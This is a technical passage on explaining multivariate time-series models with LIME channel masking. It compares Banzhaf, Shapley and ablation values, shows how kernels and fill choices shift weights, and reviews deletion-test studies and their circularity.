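This quantity is the *Banzhaf value*, which comes from the study of voting. A voter's Banzhaf power is the fraction of the other voters' possible vote combinations in which that voter's vote decides the result. Here, the channel is the voter, its real content is the vote, and the model's score is the result.

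In *Kernel Banzhaf*, Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) prove the equivalence in a few lines. They code a kept feature as +½ and a replaced one as −½. Over all possible masks, the products of any two columns then sum to zero, so no feature's coefficient depends on another's column. Their regression has no intercept, but adding one would not change the coefficients because each column also sums to zero. They know of no earlier work on this regression, but *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of methods that remove parts of a model's input, had already reported that LIME gives Banzhaf values when all samples are weighted equally and the regression has no penalty.

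One could also skip the regression and subtract the two averages directly. Both calculations approach the same answer, but the regression needs fewer model calls because it accounts for the other channels' effects. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches on eight datasets with 8 to 241 features, using 20 model evaluations per feature. The median squared error, relative to the size of the true values, was at most 0.0012 for their regression and between 0.037 and 0.055 for a method that subtracts averages and reuses every sample for every feature.

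### Banzhaf, Shapley and ablation

Mardaoui and Garreau analyse a text model that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. A time-series model of the same form would return 1 if channel 1 is intact, or if channels 2 and 3 are both intact, and 0 otherwise. For each state of channels 2 and 3, the table gives the effect of keeping channel 1 and that state's share in three averages.

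| Channels 2 and 3 | Score with channel 1 kept | Score with it replaced | Difference | Banzhaf | Shapley | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both replaced | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Only 2 kept | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Only 3 kept | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both kept | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |

*Single-channel ablation* uses only the last row. It replaces one channel in the real window and leaves the rest alone, so channel 1 gets 0. The Banzhaf value is 3/4, and that is the channel weight. The Shapley value, which SHAP estimates, is 2/3:

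$$\phi_c=\frac1C\sum_{S\not\ni c}\binom{C-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[v(S\cup\{c\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

When we restore the channels in random order, channel c is equally likely to be first, second or last, so each possible number of other intact channels gets the same total share.

Channels 2 and 3 each have a Banzhaf value of 1/4, a Shapley value of 1/6 and an ablation value of 0. All three channels therefore have an ablation value of 0, even though the model would return 0 if it lost all of them.

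The Shapley values always add up to the score of the real window minus the score of pure fill, which is 1 in this example, so the user can treat them as shares of that difference. The channel weights add up to 1.25 here, and in general their sum has no fixed relation to the prediction. A statement such as "channel 1 accounts for 60% of the score" therefore needs Shapley values. *Explaining by Removing* favours Shapley values partly for this reason, though it allows that the better choice may depend on the use.

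With Banzhaf values, if the user merges two channels into one mask entry, the merged entry's weight is the sum of the two old weights. The merger can also change the weights of other channels. For example, if any one of three channels is enough for a score of 1, each has a weight of 0.25. Merging two of them gives the pair a weight of 0.50, but also raises the third channel's weight to 0.50. Weights from grouped and ungrouped explanations are therefore not comparable, even for channels that the user didn't merge.

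The choice of average is separate from the choice of fill. IME, a method from 2010, fills removed features with uniform draws between their extreme values, much as Feng and Chaspari do, but then computes Shapley values. Either calculation could use the same model outputs.

With six channels, the averages differ more:

| Other channels kept | States | Banzhaf | Shapley | Ablation | Kernel with σ = 1 |
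|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.1% | 16.7% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 5 | 15.6% | 16.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 10 | 31.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 10 | 31.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 28.3% |
| 4 | 5 | 15.6% | 16.7% | 0% | 38.4% |
| 5 | 1 | 3.1% | 16.7% | 100% | 20.9% |

In the Banzhaf column, the comparison between the real window and the same window with one channel replaced supplies only 3% of the average. Most of the average comes from comparisons in which two or three of the other five channels are intact. With 30 channels, a typical comparison would have about 15 channels of noise, so the weight would mostly describe how the model treats windows that are half noise.

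### How a kernel shifts the average

The last column of the table uses Tan and colleagues' kernel with σ = 1, which multiplies a sample's weight by $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, for each channel replaced. With this kernel, the single difference that ablation uses makes up 21% of the average.

For any kernel that multiplies the sample weight by the same factor r per replaced channel, the result is easy to describe. The channel weight is the average difference when each other channel stays intact with probability

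$$q=\frac{1}{1+r}$$

The value of q is 0.5 when all samples have equal weight and 0.73 when the kernel width σ is 1. As the kernel narrows, q approaches 1 and the channel weight approaches the effect of ablating that channel alone. With six channels, the LIME package's default kernel for tables would give q = 0.54, which is close to the value with no kernel.

*Explaining by Removing* lists the sample weights that reproduce the other averages exactly. Using only the original and the masks that replace one channel gives the ablations. The Shapley values come from

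$$\pi(S)=\frac{C-1}{\binom{C}{|S|}\,|S|\,(C-|S|)}$$

where S is now the set of all channels the mask keeps. With six channels, a mask that keeps one or five gets 0.167, and a mask that keeps three gets 0.028. The formula divides by zero for the full and empty masks, so the program has to make the surrogate match those two scores exactly. LIME's usual kernels favour only nearly complete windows, whereas this one favours nearly complete and nearly empty windows alike.

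LIME's cosine kernel for text doesn't multiply by a constant factor, so the averages are slightly inexact. Suppose a model returns 1 only if two particular channels out of six are intact. Each of the two gets a weight of 0.50 with equal sample weights and 0.62 with the cosine kernel at its default width. The ablation value is 1, so the kernel moves the weight about a quarter of the way from 0.50 to that value. It also gives the four channels that the model ignores 0.004 each instead of zero.

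That leak is harmless, but the choice of masks can cause a bigger one. If the program draws the number of replaced channels first and weights the samples equally, the two necessary channels get 0.47 and the four ignored ones get −0.03 each. The mask entries are no longer independent, so the regression uses the ignored channels to fit part of the interaction between the other two. A small nonzero weight therefore doesn't prove that the model uses a channel. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove that under LIME's default settings for tables, ignored features get a weight of exactly zero in the limit of many samples. This is because LIME alters each feature independently and the kernel multiplies a sample's weight by a constant factor for each altered feature.

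Because the weight depends on q, a different kernel width can reverse its sign without either value being wrong. Suppose keeping a channel raises the score by 0.4 when a second channel is masked and lowers it by 0.2 when the second channel is present. The weight is the average of these two effects, 0.4(1 − q) − 0.2q, which is 0.10 for q = 0.5 and −0.04 for q = 0.73.

*Regional Explanations* (2026) describes a test with a random forest on a credit dataset of 1,000 people and 20 variables. A slight change in kernel width reversed the sign of 20% of the LIME coefficients. Some of those coefficients may have been so close to zero that their sign meant little.

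### Models that respond to a channel's level

The simplest useful case is a model that depends linearly on the mean of each channel:

$$f(X)=a+\sum_{c=1}^{C}\beta_c\,\bar x_c$$

$\bar x_c$ is the mean of channel c over the window and $\beta_c$ is the model's slope for it. If uniform noise between $m_c$ and $M_c$ replaces the channel, the mean of the fill is the *midrange* on average. So

$$v(z)=a+\sum_{c=1}^{C}\beta_c\left[z_c\,\bar x_c+(1-z_c)\,\frac{m_c+M_c}{2}\right]$$

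This is already linear in the mask, so the surrogate can reproduce it exactly. The weight is the amount by which v rises when $z_c$ goes from 0 to 1:

$$w_c=\beta_c\left(\bar x_c-\frac{m_c+M_c}{2}\right)$$

The weight is the slope times the difference between the observed mean and the midrange. It is the same whichever other channels are masked, so the Banzhaf value, the Shapley value and the ablation all agree, and the choice of kernel doesn't change the result.

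Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and runs from 0 to 4. Its midrange is also 2, so its weight is zero whether the slope is 0.001 or 1,000, even if the model uses no other channel.

If one of the channel's 200 values rises from 4 to 10, the mean goes up by only 0.03 and the model's output hardly changes. But the range is now 0 to 10 and the midrange is 5, so the weight is about −3 times the slope. A single spike, perhaps from a sensor fault, can make a channel that seemed irrelevant look like the most important one in the window. If the program uses the range over the whole dataset, a spike in one recording changes the channel's weight in the explanation of every window.

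Garreau and von Luxburg found the same problem in LIME for tables. That program divides each feature's range into bins, and a mask entry of 1 means the altered value falls in the same bin as the original. For a linear model, a feature's weight is its slope times the gap between the mean of the original's bin and the average of the other bins' means. If the original is in the middle bin, the gap can be zero. They tested a linear model with ten features spread evenly between −10 and 10. The explanation showed clear weights with four bins per feature, but when they used five bins for the same example, all ten weights were close to zero. They call this undesirable because the number of bins has nothing to do with the model.

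The zero weight correctly means that this channel's content produces the same output that random content would produce on average. It is misleading only if the user asked whether the model uses the channel. Changing the fill causes the same problem in other cases. With the dataset mean as the fill, the weight is zero for any channel whose average in the window is typical, although most readers would at least expect that zero.

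Models that respond to changes instead of levels escape the midrange. If the slope differs between time steps, the formula becomes

$$w_c=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta_{t,c}\left(x_{t,c}-\frac{m_c+M_c}{2}\right)$$

If a model subtracts a channel's average in the first half of the window from its average in the second, the slopes add up to zero, so the midrange cancels out of the weight. The weight is then the slope times the observed rise, so a spike in another recording does not affect it.

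### What the sign means

A positive weight means that the channel's observed content raises the output relative to random content, not that higher values raise the output.

Suppose a model's risk score rises by 0.01 for every extra heartbeat per minute, and masking replaces the heart rate with random values from the dataset's range of 30 to 200, which average 115. A patient averaging 105, which is fast for an adult at rest, gets a weight of 0.01 × (105 − 115) = −0.10. The weight is negative because the patient's heart rate is below the average fill, even though the model assigns higher risk to faster heart rates. A doctor might misread the sign as evidence that the fast heart rate is reassuring, or that the model has learned something backwards. If the fill had been a typical rate of 80, the weight would have been +0.25.

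When the slope is negative and the mean is below the midrange, both factors are negative, so the weight is positive even though higher values would lower the score.

Other versions of LIME give coefficients that do show the direction. According to *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), LIME recovers the slopes of a linear model as the number of samples grows, if it doesn't use bins and the features are independent and normally distributed. For the heart-rate model, that coefficient would be 0.01 per beat for every patient. The channel weight also depends on how the patient's window differs from the fill, so it is −0.10 for one patient and would be +0.35 for another with a rate of 150.

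### Two channels that depend on each other

When the effect of one channel depends on another, the weights can fail to distinguish between very different models. The table shows the outputs of three two-channel models for masks 00, 10, 01 and 11, in that order. The two channels always get the same values.

| The output is 1 if | Outputs | Each weight | Each ablation | Intercept | R² | Each weight, kernel with σ = 1 |
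|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one is kept | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| both are kept | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| exactly one is kept | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.46 |

Masking one channel changes the prediction by 0 if either channel is enough, and by 1 if the model needs both. An engineer who wants to know whether a sensor can fail safely needs to tell these cases apart, but the channel weights are 0.5 in both, and R² is the same. With equal sample weights, only the intercept differs, and people rarely report it.

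The kernel separates the two cases because it pulls each weight toward the ablation, which is a reason to use one. It is simpler to report the ablations next to the weights, which requires one extra mask per channel. An ablation far below the weight suggests that another channel can substitute for this one, and an ablation far above it suggests that the channel works only in combination with others.

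A fault detector could behave like the third model. When one of two sensors starts jumping randomly, the detector reports a faulty sensor. When both jump, it treats the jumps as shaking of the machine itself and reports no sensor fault. Keeping a channel lowers the output by 1 if the other channel is intact and raises it by 1 if the other is noise, so the average effect is zero. The surrogate returns 0.5 for every mask and explains none of the variation. Both weights are zero, which wrongly suggests that the model ignores both channels, and R² is the only warning in the usual output.

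When a joint effect involves more than two channels, their weights shrink quickly. *What does LIME really see in images?* derives the weights for a model that returns 1 only if every pixel of some shape is bright. If the shape covers $p$ image patches and all samples count equally, each patch gets a weight of about $1/2^{p-1}$. For a time-series model that returns 1 only when all six of its channels are intact, each weight would be 1/32, or about 0.03, although replacing any one channel would take the score from 1 to 0. Each channel's Shapley value would be 1/6.

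In the image analysis, a patch's weight doesn't depend on how much of the shape it contains. If only a sliver falls into a second patch, each patch still gets half the weight. Likewise, if a model needs a long pattern in one channel and a single value in another, LIME gives both channels the same weight.

### What researchers have proved about LIME

Most of the theory comes from Damien Garreau and his co-authors. They prove that LIME's weights converge as the number of samples grows, and they calculate the limit for models simple enough to check by hand. The proofs assume no regularization penalty and a bounded model output, such as a class probability.

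*Explaining the Explainer* (2020) analyzed a simplified version of LIME for tabular data. For a linear model, the weights were proportional to the model's partial derivatives, the rates at which the output changes with each feature. But a poorly chosen parameter could make an important feature disappear from the explanation. LIME's surrogate model also generally had some error, even close to the example.

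The later papers cover versions of LIME that people actually use. The limits in this table are for equal sample weights.

| Data | A mask entry of 1 means | Limit of the weight | Weight for a linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | The value stays in its bin | Average output with the bin kept, minus the average with it changed | Slope × (mean of the original's bin − average of the other bins' means) |
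| Images | The patch stays | Average output with the patch kept, minus the average with it replaced | Sum over the patch of slope × (pixel − fill) |
| Text | The word stays | About 3 × (average output with the word kept − the same average over all words) | About 1.36 × slope × the word's TF-IDF score |

TF-IDF is a word's frequency in the document, scaled up if the word is rare elsewhere. The factor 1.36 appears because the text models normalise TF-IDF scores, so deleting some words raises the scores of those that remain. The text formula differs from the others because the text program's mask entries are correlated. The text results are also approximations, which become more accurate as the number of distinct words increases.

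The analysis for images also covers nonlinear models. If the model is smooth, LIME's weights should resemble integrated gradients, a method that averages the model's gradient along a straight path from the fill to the original and multiplies that average by the difference between them. The formula "slope times (observed minus fill)" would then extend to neural networks, with an average slope replacing the fixed one.

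The two methods agree less as networks get more complicated. For a network with one hidden layer, their five highest-ranked patches overlapped almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on Tan and colleagues' measure. The overlap fell to 0.71 at twelve layers and 0.35 for InceptionV3, a large image classifier. Chance would give about 0.05. The linear formula is therefore a useful first guess for a small smooth model but a poor one for a large network.

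Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived the limit for a simple transformer. The model has one layer with K attention heads. Each head turns a word into a list of numbers, its value vector v, and decides how much attention α to give it. A final layer W turns the result into a score. LIME replaces deleted words with a placeholder, marked h below. For long documents in which every word is different, the weight of a word is approximately

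$$w\approx\frac{3}{2K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}W^{(i)}\left(\alpha^{(i)}v^{(i)}-\alpha_h^{(i)}v_h^{(i)}\right)$$

This again has the form of observed minus fill. A word gets almost no weight if its attention times its value is close to the placeholder's, however much attention it receives. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the placeholder should be chosen carefully. Their approximation agreed well with LIME's output on film reviews, including reviews with repeated words. But their model has no skip connections and no nonlinear layers after the attention step, and they warn that the approximation errors could build up over several layers.

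The attention result doesn't apply directly to channel masks. In a transformer for time series, each time step usually corresponds to a word in a text model. Replacing a channel therefore changes every position and the attention weights between positions, whereas deleting a word changes one position.

### Whether any theory covers time series

No published theorem seems to give the limit of LIME's weights for time series. *ShapeX* (2025) has theory for time-series classifiers, but it gives a causal reading of Shapley values for segments of time rather than channels. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* covers explanations of a model's overall behaviour. It defines a faithful explanation as one that respects a graph of which values influence which later ones, and proves that methods giving each input a single score cannot meet this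 standard. LIME's channel weights are single scores, but they explain one window, so the result is a reason not to average them over many windows to explain the model as a whole.

The gap matters less than it might seem, because the limit theorem for images barely depends on its inputs being images. It requires a bounded model, a fixed fill, independent coin flips and a division of the input into parts. The parts don't have to be contiguous, so the columns of a window can serve as parts. Random fills add scatter to the outputs, but the scatter averages out and v(z) takes the place of the model's output. The theorem for tables already allows random replacement values.

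There is still no formula for v(z) itself in terms of a recurrent network's parameters. An LSTM's gates act on every value and depend on all the channels at once, so noise in one channel can change how the network handles the others. *Regional Explanations* mentions work in progress on LIME coefficients for piecewise-linear functions, which include many common neural networks but not standard LSTMs, whose gate functions are curved. For now, finding v(z) for an LSTM means running it on altered windows and averaging the scores.

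## How much the explanation changes with the perturbation scheme

For an LSTM, only experiments can show how much the channel weights depend on the fill, the unit and the other choices. Few researchers have compared the weights themselves. Most score each explanation with a *deletion test* and compare the scores, so their results depend on how that test works.

### The deletion test

A deletion test checks whether the inputs an explanation ranks highest affect the model's output. The tester replaces the highest-ranked input, runs the model, then replaces the next one as well, and so on. If the ranking is good, the output should change quickly.

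A quick change proves little by itself, because some fills upset a model wherever they go. Many researchers therefore run the test a second time, starting with the lowest-ranked input, and compare the two runs. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, use the degradation score:

$$\mathrm{DS}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(p_i^{\text{lowest first}}-p_i^{\text{highest first}}\right)$$

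Here $p_i$ is the probability of the class after i replacements, and m is the number of replacements. Suppose the probability falls to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 when the highest-ranked inputs are replaced first, and to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 when the lowest-ranked are replaced first. The score is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.47. A score of zero means the order made no difference, and a negative score means the lowest-ranked inputs mattered more. For forecasting models, researchers usually track the model's error instead of a probability.

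Like the explanation, the test needs a fill. If both use the same fill, the test is circular, because it repeats part of the calculation that produced the explanation. Suppose a model's output is 0.1 times the mean of channel A plus 0.1 times the mean of channel B. Both channels range from 0 to 10 over the dataset, so uniform noise averages 5. Channel A averages 6 in the window and 2 in the dataset, and channel B averages 8 in the window and 7 in the dataset.

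| Fill | Weight of A | Weight of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean | 0.40 | 0.10 | A |
| Uniform noise | 0.10 | 0.30 | B |

If the tester fills masked channels with dataset means, replacing A lowers the output by 0.40 and replacing B lowers it by 0.10, so the explanation that ranks A first scores higher. If the tester fills them with uniform noise, replacing B has the larger effect, and the other explanation scores higher. Each explanation is correct for the fill used to produce it, and the test can't show which fill is better.

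In this model, a channel's weight equals the fall measured in the test. When channels interact, the two can differ because the weight averages over many masks. An explanation can then do badly even in a test that uses its own fill, but it still has an advantage there over explanations made with other fills. A fair comparison between fills needs several test fills, preferably including one that no explanation used.

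### Size, order and first place

Changing the fill can change the size of the weights, their order, or which channel comes first. In a linear model like the one above, the change in a channel's weight is

$$w_c^{\text{new}}-w_c^{\text{old}}=\beta_c\,(\text{old fill}-\text{new fill})$$

where the fills are averages. Going from dataset means to uniform noise lowers A's weight by 0.30 and raises B's by 0.20. Since A was only 0.30 ahead, B overtakes it. Smaller shifts would have changed the sizes and left the order alone.

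If changing the perturbation scheme halves every weight, the ranking stays the same, but a statement such as "this channel raised the score by 0.40" no longer holds. Few readers would mind if the fourth and fifth channels swapped places, but if a different channel comes first, a doctor may look at a different measurement.

None of the usual measures captures every change in an explanation. Deletion scores and rank correlation depend only on how the weights order the inputs, so they give no information about the size of the weights. Cosine similarity compares the proportions in two lists of weights, so it stays at 1 if every weight doubles. It can also stay close to 1 when the two largest weights swap places. For example, the lists (0.40, 0.38, 0.10) and (0.38, 0.40, 0.10) have a cosine similarity of 0.999.

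There is some evidence that the strength of a perturbation can affect the size of the effects without changing their order. *PAX-TS* (Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou, 2025) explains forecasts by shifting part of a series up or down by a few percent and dividing the change in the forecast by the size of the shift. In early experiments, this ratio was about the same for different shifts in the same direction, so a larger shift would increase all the effects in proportion. But replacing a whole channel with noise is a much bigger change, and a neural network may not respond to it proportionally.

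### LIME with five fills

Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, come closest to directly testing the fill for LIME on multivariate series. They used data from a NASA simulator and a convolutional network with 1.5 million parameters that predicted how long an aircraft engine would run before failing. Each window had 20 channels, including fan speed, fuel flow and several temperatures and pressures, over 160 time steps.

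They explained 256 windows with LIME and SHAP, masking segments of the series rather than whole channels. They tried five fills: zero, one, the segment's own mean, uniform noise between the channel's minimum and maximum, and normal noise with the channel's mean and standard deviation. They had standardised the channels, so a fill of zero is the channel's mean and a fill of one is one standard deviation above it.

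| Fill | Selectivity, LIME | Selectivity, SHAP | Stability, LIME | Stability, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.835 | 0.800 | 0.554 | 0.226 |
| One | 0.728 | 0.692 | 0.349 | 0.200 |
| Normal noise | 0.582 | 0.581 | 0.131 | 0.037 |
| Segment mean | 0.573 | 0.582 | 0.130 | 0.033 |
| Uniform noise | 0.560 | 0.581 | 0.109 | 0.027 |

Selectivity measures how the model's error changes in a deletion test that removes ten points at a time. Stability is the rank correlation between how different the windows are and how different their explanations are. Higher values are better for both.

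The fill mattered much more than the choice between LIME and SHAP. LIME's selectivity varied by 0.275 across the fills, while LIME and SHAP differed by at most 0.036 with the same fill. How LIME compared with methods that use the network's internals also depended on the fill. With zeros, LIME had the highest selectivity in the study, ahead of Grad-CAM at 0.741. With uniform noise, it beat only saliency maps, at 0.450.

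However, these scores don't show that zero is the best fill. Solís-Martín and colleagues say their test removes features by setting them to zero "for example". If they always used zeros, the zero-fill explanations had the circular advantage. If they used each explanation's own fill, the five scores come from five different tests.

Another of the researchers' measures suggests that they always replaced features with zeros when testing explanations, whichever fill value LIME used. They replaced the most important features, explained the altered window again, and checked whether those features had dropped to the bottom of the ranking. On a scale from 0 (top) to 1 (bottom), LIME scored 0.753 with a fill of zero and 0.069 with a fill of one. If the researchers had put in ones when LIME's fill was one, masking those features would have changed nothing, and LIME should have given them almost no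 weight. The features stayed near the top, which could happen if the test had put in zeros.

The stability scores have a problem too. When Solís-Martín and colleagues explained identical windows twice, LIME gave identical results every time with a fill of zeros or ones, but in only about one of 256 cases with the segment mean. The segment mean isn't random, so the fill can't explain this difference. The runs may have handled the random masks differently, which would also affect the stability scores.

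The effect is similarly large for LIME on photographs. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) measured a classifier's accuracy on 512 images after removing the 20 patches that LIME ranked highest, so lower accuracy means a better ranking. With one way of dividing the images into patches, accuracy was 0.570 when LIME had blacked patches out, 0.348 when it had grayed them out, and 0.229 when it had used a technique called layer masking. Across three ways of dividing the images, the masking technique changed accuracy by 0.33 to 0.37, while the way of dividing them changed it by 0.17 to 0.26.

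### The same explanation under different test fills

Baer and colleagues kept the explanations fixed and changed only the fill in the deletion test. They used four single-channel datasets: FordA and FordB (engine noise), Wafer (semiconductor production) and ElectricDevices (household electricity use). They trained two networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, and explained up to 300 series per class with five methods that score time points, none of which was LIME. The table gives the average degradation scores on ResNet for feature occlusion, the only one of the five that replaces parts of the input.

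| Test fill | FordA | FordB | Wafer | ElectricDevices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.130 | 0.058 | 0.138 | 0.271 |
| Average of recent values | 0.127 | 0.062 | 0.329 | 0.272 |
| Normal noise | 0.088 | 0.030 | −0.164 | −0.008 |
| Uniform noise | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.034 | 0.156 |

On Wafer, the same explanations look good with one test fill and worse than useless with another. The fill can also reverse how methods compare. For InceptionTime on Wafer, feature occlusion scored best of the five methods with zeros (0.278) and worst with normal noise (−0.204).

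The uniform noise, which ranged from each series' minimum to its maximum, produced scores near zero on three of the four datasets. The same rankings got clearly positive scores with other fills, so the low scores don't mean the rankings were bad. Jagged noise may disturb a network about equally wherever it falls. A low score in a test with uniform noise therefore may not mean that a LIME explanation has failed.

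The test's result also depended on the class of the series. Baer and colleagues calculated an adjusted score by subtracting half the gap between the two classes' scores from the average. With two classes of equal size, this is the lower of the two scores. For FordA with zeros as the fill, the adjustment lowered the score from 0.130 to 0.005. One class therefore scored about 0.005 and the other about 0.255, although the explanation method, the network and the fill were the same.

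They suspect that networks learn to associate certain fill values with a class. If a network associates a flat stretch at zero with class 0, replacing points in a class 0 series with zeros can leave the prediction unchanged or even strengthen it, however important those points were. This might also explain an earlier result they cite, in which none of 16 fills changed the predicted label of more than about 60% of the series in most datasets. On FordB, a constant fill of about 0.5 worked better than zero, while negative constants generally gave negative adjusted scores.

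Channel weights can have the same problem. Suppose a model assigns a 0.95 probability of class 0 to a window containing only fill values. If the channels don't interact, a real class 0 window with a probability of 0.97 has only 0.02 to divide among its channels, while a class 1 window with a 0.97 probability of class 1 has 0.92. The weights for the second window will be much larger, even if the model uses the channels in the same way for both. Very small weights are also harder to rank.

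Zeros and means can also give very different test results. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) tested explanations by masking the 10% of points they ranked highest. On one dataset, the model's performance score after masking the points Dynamask ranked highest was 0.816 with means and 0.361 with zeros. For randomly chosen points, the fill made almost no difference (0.939 and 0.940). On another dataset, it made almost no difference for Dynamask's points either (0.778 and 0.777).

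### Deletion scores and known answers

Researchers can use artificial data to check whether a deletion test gives higher scores to explanations that identify the right part of the series. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) built eight datasets of single-channel series with 150 time steps. They added a known pattern, such as a pulse or a sine wave, to random noise. The two classes differed only in the height or length of the pattern.

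The explanations located the pattern better in class 1, where it was higher or longer, on seven of the eight datasets. Explanations for class 0 scored better on the deletion test on six of the eight. Rank correlations between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.291 across datasets and classes.

The deletion test may still be right in these cases. For example, a network may recognise a level shift from its edges, and an explanation that marks only the edges then gets a low score for finding the pattern. The result is less worrying for channel weights, which are meant to measure how the model responds to replacement. It is a bigger problem for anyone who uses a good deletion score as evidence that the highest-ranked channel is what distinguishes the classes.

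### When the explanation and the test both change

Papadeas and colleagues varied the values used to replace data in both the explanation and the test. Their explanations were SHAP values for time segments, computed with either zeros or the average training series as the replacement. One deletion test had four versions, which replaced points with normal noise or means. The other replaced points with the average series of the class least like the predicted one, according to the model, and also measured how quickly the prediction recovered when the original values were restored.

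For most combinations of dataset and classifier, none of this made much difference. The dataset and the classifier largely determined the score, whatever the fill, the segmenter or the version of the test. But there were three clear exceptions:

- On GunPoint, a single-channel dataset of hand movements, the class-average test favoured the average fill and the other test favoured zeros. The classifier was MiniRocket, which combines many convolution filters with a linear model.
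- On MilitaryPress, which records eight body positions during an exercise, the same classifier gave mixed results. Two versions of the noise-and-means test favoured zeros and two favoured the average fill. Even the two versions that used normal noise disagreed.
- On the star-brightness recordings, with a ResNet, tests with the global mean favoured zeros and tests with the local mean favoured the average fill. With noise in the test, the two fills scored about the same.

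In the few cases with substantial differences, Papadeas and colleagues prefer the average fill. The class-average test supports them on GunPoint and MilitaryPress, but it may be partly circular, because the average series of a class is probably closer to the average training series than to a line of zeros.

Papadeas and colleagues suggest that the contradictions arise because they left out one step of the original noise-and-means test, which is to train the classifier on data with added noise so that noisy inputs resemble its training data. They skipped this step because it lowered the accuracy of classifiers other than neural networks. Explaining an existing model with uniform noise could produce similar contradictions, because such a model usually hasn't been trained on noisy data either.

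### Segments and groups

Schlegel and colleagues evaluated TS-MULE, their toolkit for applying LIME to segments, with different segmenters, datasets and networks. They replaced the highest-ranked points with zeros, measured the relative change in the forecast error, and divided it by the change from replacing random points. A score above 1 means the explanation did better than chance. In each table cell, the first number is for the slope algorithm and the second is for SAX.

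| Data and window length | Convolutional network | Plain deep network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air quality, 24 steps | 1.31 / 1.24 | 2.11 / 2.58 | 1.95 / 2.23 |
| Beijing air quality at several sites, 24 steps | 1.3 / 1.10 | 6.76 / 8.00 | 3.97 / 4.15 |
| Interstate traffic, 72 steps | 3.39 / 1.55 | 0.18 / 1.16 | 9.29 / 7.34 |

On the air-quality data, the two segmenters' scores never differ by more than about a fifth, while the scores for different networks differ by a factor of up to seven. On the traffic data, the choice of segmenter matters more, but neither segmenter is better for all three networks. Schlegel and colleagues note that the plain deep network was much less accurate than the others on the traffic data, which may explain its low scores.

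Their score uses absolute changes, so an explanation gets the same credit whether replacing its highest-ranked points improves or worsens the forecast. The score can also become very large when replacing random points has almost no effect. A score of 9.29 therefore doesn't mean the explanation is eight times as good as one with a score of 1.16.

Kim and Park's results allow a rare comparison of several choices on the same data. They used a bidirectional LSTM to forecast the load on an electrical transformer from seven variables, and explained its forecasts with Shapley values for groups of channels within time segments. A higher deletion score means a larger increase in the model's error.

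| Change | Score before | Score after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero fill instead of mean fill | 28.90 | 27.75 | −4% |
| Noise instead of mean fill | 28.90 | 27.51 | −5% |
| Minimum segment length 16 instead of 10 | 28.90 | 26.49 | −8% |
| Equal segments instead of detected changes | 25.86 | 23.25 | −10% |
| Single channels instead of groups | 25.86 | 18.15 | −30% |

The choice of unit mattered most here, and the choice of fill mattered least. The effect of the fill is too small to support a preference for means, because the standard version of the method varies by more than twice as much across four of the paper's tables. Its scores on this dataset range from 25.86 to 28.90, presumably because other settings differed. Mean fill may also have had the circular advantage, because Kim and Park normally use it in both the explanation and the test.

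They also checked how much an explanation changes with the background data. They took one test window from each of four datasets, explained each one with ten different background sets, and calculated the cosine similarity between the resulting importance maps. Their own method was consistently stable, and Kernel SHAP, which treated each value as a unit, was the least stable.

This may be a weak test of the fill's effect. The method uses background data only to calculate each variable's mean. In the main experiments, the background contained up to 3,000 training samples. If the background sets were that large here and the samples were independent, the standard error of a mean would be about 1/55 of the variable's standard deviation, so the fill would hardly have changed. Kernel SHAP's instability may come from too few model calls for so many units.

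### Whole channels replaced with real ones

Choi, Park and Cho (2026), in *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting*, perturbed whole channels, as channel-masking LIME does, but measured importance by the increase in forecast error across many windows. They replaced a channel's whole history with the same channel's history from another window. When they replaced several channels, they took all the replacements from the same donor window.

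Their main model was iTransformer, a transformer that models relationships between channels. For each variable being forecast, they left its own history intact and replaced different sets of the other channels. They used a simple ridge predictor to pick the most useful channels for two of the sets, one for a single forecast length and one for all lengths together. Another set contained the same number of channels chosen at random. The table shows the percentage increase in forecast error.

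| Data and forecast length | Useful for this length | Useful for all lengths | Random | All other channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, 336 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 1.70 |
| ETTh1, 720 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 3.47 | 3.55 |
| ETTm1, 720 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 1.57 | 2.54 |
| Electricity, 192 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 32.10 |
| Electricity, 336 | 1.42 | 1.36 | 0.69 | 20.03 |
| Solar, 336 | 13.44 | 13.22 | 7.30 | 34.49 |
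| Solar, 720 | 8.42 | 12.92 | 7.98 | 31.86 |
| Weather, 720 | 0.17 | 0.16 | −0.09 | 0.47 |

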